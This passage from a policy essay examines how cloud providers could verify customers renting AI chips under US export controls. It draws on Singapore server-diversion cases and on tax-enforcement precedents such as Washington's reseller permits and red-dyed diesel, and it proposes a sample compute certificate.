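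In November 2026 prosecutors turned to the next companies in the chain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police charged an officer of both companies under the money laundering law, alleging he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from fraud. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold 7,336 chips, though AsiaOne doesn't give a chip count.

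Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it could bring these charges because lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law, wherever the servers end up. That is a good argument for asking foreign buyers for a clear statement, since penalties under US law are hard to collect abroad. In this case, police in the buyers' own country seized or froze more than S$56 million in assets.

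Another Singapore investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. Police and customs officers began investigating several companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

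The US Commerce Department had opened its own inquiry in 2024. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. A supplier can't act on government suspicions it doesn't know about, and the two departments haven't disclosed when Nvidia first learned of theirs.

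Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and said in December 2025 that US and Malaysian officials and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China was "thoroughly investigated and debunked." China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports both companies' statements. In February 2026 Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over the declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role. Their investigation of the company and six other people was still open in mid-November.

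Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count could show whether chips are missing. The lawyers would also need the company's customer records, and a way to check them, to find out who has been renting the rest.

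Singapore's police faced a similar difficulty with the servers. The ministry said the police "could not rely solely on declarations" and needed records from the places where the servers came from and ended up. It said that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that US authorities had provided little information about the company despite repeated requests. A data center has even fewer ways to check a customer's declaration, because it can't open a criminal investigation or ask a foreign government for records.

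## Stronger certificates and how they would apply to compute

Tax authorities have long known that a buyer's declaration can be very weak evidence by itself. Several have made false declarations harder to write, easier to spot or less profitable, mostly without requiring sellers to investigate buyers. Each method has a rough equivalent for rented chips, though each equivalent has drawbacks.

### Washington stops taking the buyer's word

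Until 2010, a business in Washington State wrote its own resale certificate. Anybody could get the form from the Washington State Department of Revenue's website, according to the department's *Summary of 2009 Tax Legislation* (2009). The department's *2005-2012 Legacy and Lessons Learned* describes a mini-mart owner who buys tires for his own car and claims they are for resale. Some people took out business licenses just to sign these certificates.

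The department put the cost of the abuse at $100 million a year in state and local tax, which seems high compared with its own research. *Department of Revenue Compliance Study* (Gutmann, 2008) estimated that registered businesses left $137.6 million of state and local sales tax unreported in 2004, from all causes, including honest mistakes. Either certificate abuse accounted for most of that amount, or much of the abuse led to unpaid use tax, which totaled about another $112 million.

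More audits wouldn't have solved the problem. The department could audit only 2% or 3% of its 480,000 active businesses each year. If each audit looks back four years, a false claim has roughly a 10% chance of being audited, far below the two-thirds chance needed to deter lying when the penalty is 50%. The original bill would have doubled the penalty to 100%, but that would have lowered the required chance only to one half.

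*Reseller Permits to Replace Resale Certificates* (Washington State Department of Revenue, 2009) describes how the state began deciding who could buy for resale without paying sales tax. In September 2009 the department mailed free permits to businesses whose tax returns showed that they qualified. Other businesses could apply, and most would get a decision within 10 days, though it could take 60. The buyer gives each supplier a copy of the permit, which the supplier keeps as its record of why it charged no tax. Buyers can still use the Streamlined certificate, but those required to register with the state must write their permit number on it.

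The permits greatly reduced the number of businesses that could make the claim. Supporters of the bill testified that the state had about one million business ID numbers and 450,000 registered taxpayers, of which only 150,000 appeared to resell anything, according to the Washington State Legislature's *SB 6173* (2009). Most permits last two or four years. Construction contractors, whom supporters accused of substantial misuse, must reapply every year and report what they spent on labor and materials for each type of project.

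Officials forecast that the law would bring the state's general fund $28.9 million in the 2010 fiscal year, $73.7 million in 2011 and $82.8 million by 2013. In 2012 the department reported that abuse had "dropped sharply", but gave no figure. Its compliance studies, which estimate unpaid tax from random audits, allow a rough comparison. The table combines estimates from Gutmann, Valz's *Department of Revenue Compliance Study* (2010), and the Washington State Department of Revenue's *2016 Compliance Study* (2016) and *2018 Compliance Study* (2018).

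| Year | Share of sales tax unreported | Share of use tax unreported | System in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.7% | 25.5% | Buyers' own certificates |
| 2006 | 1.0% | 23.0% | Buyers' own certificates |
| 2011 | 1.8% | 21.5% | Permits, but the audits probably include earlier years |
| 2014 | 0.9% | 14.9% | Permits |

The sales tax figure for 2014 is barely better than the one for 2006, when buyers still wrote their own certificates. Use tax improved more, and the permits could have helped, since a buyer who misuses a certificate may well owe use tax. But the department was also mailing businesses reminders about use tax in those years, and an even earlier study had put the unreported share at 18.1%. The studies also leave out individuals and unregistered businesses. They are consistent with moderate success but don't establish it.

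The equivalent for compute would be a government register of large customers. A customer would prove its identity and ownership once and receive a number to give to every provider. The Washington State Department of Revenue's *Reseller permit verification service* describes a free service that lets a seller upload a file of its customers' permit numbers and get back a list of errors. A cloud provider could run a similar check against the register every night.

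The register would be small, because few customers rent chips by the thousand. If officials reviewed 500 applicants a year and spent 40 hours on each, at the $102.30 an hour that the Commerce Department assumed in 2024, the work would cost about $2 million. An honest start-up that needs chips this week might have to wait two months. A permit also establishes only who may make a claim. The mini-mart owner with a valid permit can still buy tires for his own car tax-free, so someone would still have to check whether each claim is true.

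### Red diesel

The United States taxes diesel for trucks on public roads but not diesel for other purposes, such as heating. A trucking company could therefore save money by putting untaxed fuel in its trucks. An inspector who looked into the tank couldn't tell, because the fuel was the same.

In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution. A buyer could still falsely claim that the fuel was for a furnace, but if it turned up in a truck, an inspector could tell from the color that it was untaxed, without tracing any paperwork.

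Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, used the addition of dye to measure how much people had been cheating. Sales of taxed diesel rose 26%, and sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Dye doesn't change how much fuel homes and trucks need, so the extra taxed sales probably replaced untaxed fuel that trucks had been burning illegally.

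In the working paper, Marion and Muehlegger also estimated how much evasion had reduced the revenue from tax increases. Before the dye, raising the tax rate by 10% raised revenue by about 6%. Without evasion, it would have raised revenue by about 8.5%.

Some evaders adapted, and sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which were not dyed, rose after the change. Still, the evidence for dyeing fuel is much better than the evidence Washington has for its permits, because the change came on a known date and affected one fuel but not its close substitute.

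A provider can't dye a computation, but it can make one kind of use awkward on particular machines. If a customer says that its 1,000 chips will run a recommender system, the provider could put that work on small groups of chips with only slow connections between the groups. Training a large model across the groups would be slow and would send heavy traffic over connections that the provider can monitor. As with the dye, the customer could still break its promise, but the violation would be easier to detect.

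The provider couldn't easily move the machines to other customers. If this left 100 of the 1,000 chips idle for 90 days, the provider would lose $540,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Some legitimate inference also needs many closely connected chips, so this marker would suit some recommender systems better than a large chatbot. Customers would also look for ways around the restriction. They might use older chips that the rules don't cover, or improve a model through reinforcement learning, much of which looks like inference.

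### Pay first, claim later

A Washington business without a reseller permit pays sales tax on goods it buys for resale, then deducts the tax on its return or asks the state for a refund. The state has the money while it decides whether to believe the business, so a dishonest buyer has to make a false claim to get it back instead of hoping to avoid an audit.

The delay costs honest buyers money. On the $1,000,000 equipment purchase with $80,000 of tax, a buyer that borrows at 8% and waits three months for its refund pays $1,600 in interest. That's a modest sum for a big manufacturer, but contractors strongly objected to Washington's bill, which would have made them all pay first. They testified that they would have to borrow more from banks during a recession.

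The legislature compromised by making buyers pay the tax first if most of their purchases were taxable anyway, and trusting those whose claims were more often true. According to *Big Changes in Purchases for Resale*, an account of the law by the contractors' association AGC of Washington, a contractor gets no permit if less than 25% of its labor and materials goes into retail construction, the work that qualifies. Such a contractor pays the tax when it buys and takes a credit later.

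A state gives a direct-pay permit to a large, well-run buyer, which then pays no sales tax to its suppliers and instead calculates what it owes and pays the state directly. This suits a chemical company that buys 10,000 drums of solvent before it knows how many will go into exempt production. The company decides which drums are taxable when it uses them rather than when it buys them, and the seller has no part in the decision.

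A compute rule could use the same approach by having a pharmaceutical company with audited accounts report its chip use to the government every quarter. Officials could still check the totals against the provider's invoices. The approach would be a poor idea for a company with few assets to lose.

For such a company, a deposit is the closest equivalent to paying first. The shell company described earlier stood to gain $8,000,000 from lying about a 90-day run. At a 10% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $80,000,000 to deter it, almost 15 times the rent. If detection were 90% likely, about $8,900,000 would be enough, and borrowing that sum at 8% for 90 days would cost an honest customer around $175,000, or 3% of its rental. Deposits therefore make some sense for lies that usage records are likely to expose, such as training on chips rented for inference, but little sense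 for lies about a well-hidden parent company.

Staged access needs no deposit. The customer starts with a small number of chips and gets the rest once the provider has finished checking.

### Thirty percent unless you have a form

US tax withholding on dividends paid to foreign investors combines a cautious default with a good deal of trust. An American company normally has to withhold 30% of the dividend for the government, but the investor can claim a lower rate under a tax treaty by giving the company a withholding certificate, usually Form W-8BEN, signed under penalty of perjury.

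The company may rely on the form unless it knows, or has reason to know, that it is wrong. Suppose it pays $100,000 to an investor who claims a treaty rate of 15%. It withholds $15,000 if it has a valid form and $30,000 if it doesn't. If the form gives an address in the treaty country but the company has been mailing the investor's statements somewhere else, it has reason to question the form, and it may owe the other $15,000 itself if it fails to ask. The investor has 30 days to report a change that makes the form incorrect, and most forms expire after about three years even if nothing changes.

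An investor who doesn't supply the form loses money, so the investor has a strong reason to supply it. A data center could copy this by treating every large customer without a certificate as a restricted company. Under the November rule, it could rent these customers a combined total of up to 757 H200s without a license. A customer wanting more than its share of that total would have to sign a certificate. This default wouldn't work for small customers, because a provider with a few thousand of them would exceed the limit almost immediately.

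American banks similarly use customers' statements to identify the owners of companies. Under a 2016 rule, a bank can generally rely on what a company says about its owners unless the bank knows of something that reasonably casts doubt on it. The bank has to check that each person named is real, for instance from a passport, but it usually doesn't have to check that the person owns the company. A company can therefore name a real person in place of its true owner.

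Until this year, banks had to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened a new account. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury Department that polices money laundering, relaxed this rule on February 13, 2026. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), a bank now has to do this when a company opens its first account, when facts call the earlier information into question, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. According to Mayer Brown's *More is Not Always Better* (2026), the second of these depends on what the bank itself knows.

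The order suggests that FinCEN saw little value in asking the same company the same question repeatedly, but it isn't evidence that the first answers were accurate. A cloud provider could adopt the same schedule at little cost, but start-ups change owners more often than most businesses. Requiring a new signature every year would at least reveal takeovers that honest start-ups had forgotten to report.

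### Approving the data center in advance

US export rules already include something like a permit. A "validated end user" is a company that the government has approved to receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. A rule (Federal Register, 2024) extended this program to data centers in countries where advanced chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

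The application is far longer than Washington's. A data center has to list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it, and disclose its dealings with companies on US blacklists. It also has to describe its guards, its network, its staff's access to the machines, and how much computing each type of use needs. Its national government has to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips. Officials from several US departments then decide, and may attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the data center provides to companies from countries of concern.

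After approval, the data center must accept inspections by American officials and report every six months. Before the first shipment, it also gives the exporter a certification about how it will use the chips. The process therefore still includes a buyer's statement, but only after a lot of checking. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, refusing an applicant creates no new license requirement and doesn't stop the company from getting ordinary licenses.

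The threat of losing approval can be serious. A notice in the Federal Register removed Intel, Samsung and SK hynix subsidiaries in China from the older, general version of the program. Other approvals expire automatically. In July 2026 the bureau named two technology companies in the United Arab Emirates, G42 and Core42, as approved recipients of advanced chips under a different exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau announces otherwise.

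The program approves the data center operator and relies mostly on the operator for information about its customers. The customer list in the application goes out of date as soon as a new customer signs up, and the half-yearly report may arrive after a 90-day training run has finished. Washington's permits, by contrast, go to the buyer who makes the claim. A compute rule could use both approaches, with approval for the data center and a certificate for each large customer.

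### A sample compute certificate

The illustrative certificate below combines a permit number with the "reason to know" standard for withholding certificates. A director of the customer signs it, and it expires after 12 months.

1. The customer is [legal name], registered in [country] under number [number]. Its senior managers work in [city and country].
2. Its ultimate parent is [name], whose senior managers work in [city and country]. The companies between the two are [names]. If it has no parent, it names everyone who owns 25% or more.
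3. The customer and its related companies will use at most [number] chips, with a total processing performance of [number], from this provider, and at most [number] from all providers together.
4. The customer will use the chips for [training, inference, a commercial recommender system or other work]. The work is for [the customer itself or named clients]. Anyone else who will have access to more than 250 chips has signed a separate certificate, which the customer attaches.
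5. The customer will report any planned change to these answers before making it, and any other change within five working days of learning about it.
6. The provider may record power use, chip activity and network traffic and compare them with these answers. It will not open the customer's files. It will give the readings to the government only if the law requires this or it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.
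7. The provider may send this certificate to the US Commerce Department. If an answer is false, the provider may cut off access immediately and keep the deposit of [amount], and the government may seek civil or criminal penalties.

The form asks where senior managers work because a customer asked for its "headquarters" could simply give the address on its letterhead. Without clause 3, a customer could split one project among four providers and answer each of them truthfully without revealing the whole project. The last sentence of clause 4 is adapted from resale certificates, but here the names are passed up the chain along with the promise.

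A signature alone wouldn't release the provider. The provider would also have to complete a short list of checks, which should be specific enough that it knows on the first day whether it has met its obligations. The table gives one version.

| What turns out to be false | Release if the provider | No release if the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name or registration number | Checked it against the official register | Never looked |
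| Ultimate parent | Obtained company records that fit the answer | Ignored a later contradiction, such as rent paid by an unknown company in Shenzhen |
| Chips rented from this provider | Cannot get one, since its own invoices show the number | Supplied more than the certificate allows |
| Chips rented elsewhere | Had no sign of them | Heard about the other sites from the customer |
| Type of use | Ran the required checks and followed up every alarm | Switched off the checks or left an alarm unanswered |

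A provider would lose its release if it helped the customer choose a convenient answer or belonged to the same group as the customer. A provider that received a contradictory fact would have, say, two working days to question the customer or suspend the account.

This is stricter than the release that section 317 gives a seller, but more predictable than the good-faith rule that Toolpushers failed to meet. The bureau or Congress would have to create such a release. The certificate wouldn't replace a license where the export rules require one.

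### A university, a start-up and a reseller

Suppose a university in Ohio rents 1,000 H200s for 90 days to train models of proteins. The provider finds the university's registration in minutes, and the university has no parent. Clause 4 is harder, because the administrator who signs doesn't know what forty research groups are doing. One of those groups is using 100 of the chips to do work for a drug company in Shanghai.

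The university has to name that client. The work comes to 1,583,200 TPP, well below the limit of 12,000,000, so under a rule like November's it could probably go ahead if the provider had few other restricted customers. If the group didn't disclose the client, power readings wouldn't reveal the omission, because the university would be training models, as it said. The provider would keep its release from liability, but the university would have to answer for the false statement. It has buildings, a reputation and federal grants to lose, so it would have good reason to question its researchers before signing.

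The second customer, a Boston start-up with twelve employees and $3 million in the bank, also wants 1,000 H200s. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the start-up, and a founder who lives in Shenzhen controls the holding company. On an ordinary form, the start-up could answer the question about its parent with just "Cayman Islands". Clause 2 requires it to state where the people who run the parent actually work. If they work in Shenzhen, the start-up may be a restricted company despite its Boston office.

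While the provider checks, it can let the start-up begin with 700 chips, which have a total TPP of 11,082,400. That is below the limit even if the start-up turns out to be restricted, as long as the provider has almost no other restricted customers. If records show that the holding company's managers work in Toronto, the start-up gets the other 300 chips. If they show that the managers work in Shenzhen, going above the limit requires a license.

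The certificate is weakest when the start-up forges those records well. The provider owes nothing because it has done everything on the list. The start-up can't pay the penalty, and an honest start-up couldn't afford a deposit large enough to deter a dishonest one. The government could accept that risk, refuse the release for customers with few assets, or inspect those customers itself. Inspection seems most sensible for the largest runs, since officials can ask foreign governments for records that a provider would never see.

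The third customer, a reseller in Singapore, rents 2,000 H200s from a data center in Malaysia and has thirty customers of its own. It attaches certificates for the two that use more than 250 chips each, and declares the number of chips and the country of headquarters for the other 28. It probably won't want to name those 28, because the data center could then offer them a lower price directly.

A register would solve most of this problem. The reseller could give the data center only its customers' registration numbers, and the government would hold the names. The data center would check that each number was valid and that the restricted customers together stayed below the limit. It could also ask the reseller to keep each large customer on its own machines, so that cutting off one would not disconnect the other twenty-nine.

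The data center wouldn't be released if it accepted a certificate on which the reseller had written "various clients". If one of the thirty had given the reseller a convincing false certificate, both companies would be released, as long as the reseller had made the same checks. The arrangement still depends on the reseller reporting all its customers. The data center could count the chips in use and compare the total with the certificates, but a reseller that put a hidden customer under a real customer's number might avoid detection for some time.

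### The cost to small firms

A form with seven clauses is too long for a customer who rents eight chips. Renting eight H200s for a month costs $14,400 at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the form takes two hours to complete at $118 an hour, it adds 1.6% to the customer's cost. The added cost is negligible for a large rental.

The full certificate could therefore start at 250 H200s, or about a third of the November limit. Smaller customers would give only their name and the country of their headquarters. A restricted company could open several accounts just below that level, but it would need four accounts of 249 chips to pass the limit, since three would total only 747. A provider that watches for related accounts has a fair chance of noticing all four.

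Small providers have a stronger objection than small customers, because the checks require staff and software. Providers with fewer than 758 H200s and no links to other data centers can't exceed the limit, so a rule like November's need not require certificates from them. A free register would handle the most expensive part of the checks for providers just above that size, but they would still need to buy or share a tool for checking usage.

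Opponents of Washington's permits made the harsher argument that the bill punished businesses that complied, while the others would find another way to avoid the tax. This is partly true of any certificate, because a careful company will spend days making sure its answers are right, while a dishonest one will spend ten minutes. The objection is strongest against a form that nobody checks, which is a reason to ask fewer questions and check more of the answers.

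### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer that dislikes the form can look for a provider in another country, and how easily it finds one depends on whether the rule covers companies or chips. The 2024 proposal covered American cloud companies and their resellers, so a foreign customer could have avoided it by renting from an independent company in, say, Malaysia. The November rule applies to the chips wherever they are. A certificate required for the same chips would apply in Malaysia too, and the customer would have to find a provider that ignored the rule or used chips outside American control.

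Such providers exist, or soon will, and each new restriction sends them some customers. But a restriction can work even if some people evade it. Some truckers switched to kerosene, and sales of taxed diesel still rose by about a quarter. An AI developer that has to move from a modern data center to scattered or smuggled chips will usually pay more and wait longer.

Losing honest customers would be harder to defend. The consent to usage checks is the clause most likely to drive them away, even if the provider takes only slow, coarse readings. A developer that objected might build its own data center, where no provider would check its usage.

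Foreign data centers would also need a reason to collect the certificates properly, and the validated end-user (VEU) program could provide one. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, already require an applicant to have a credible plan for complying with US export controls or a record of having done so. If the bureau accepted a working certificate system as a large part of that plan, a data center in Malaysia that questioned its customers closely could get its next chips sooner than a competitor that didn't.
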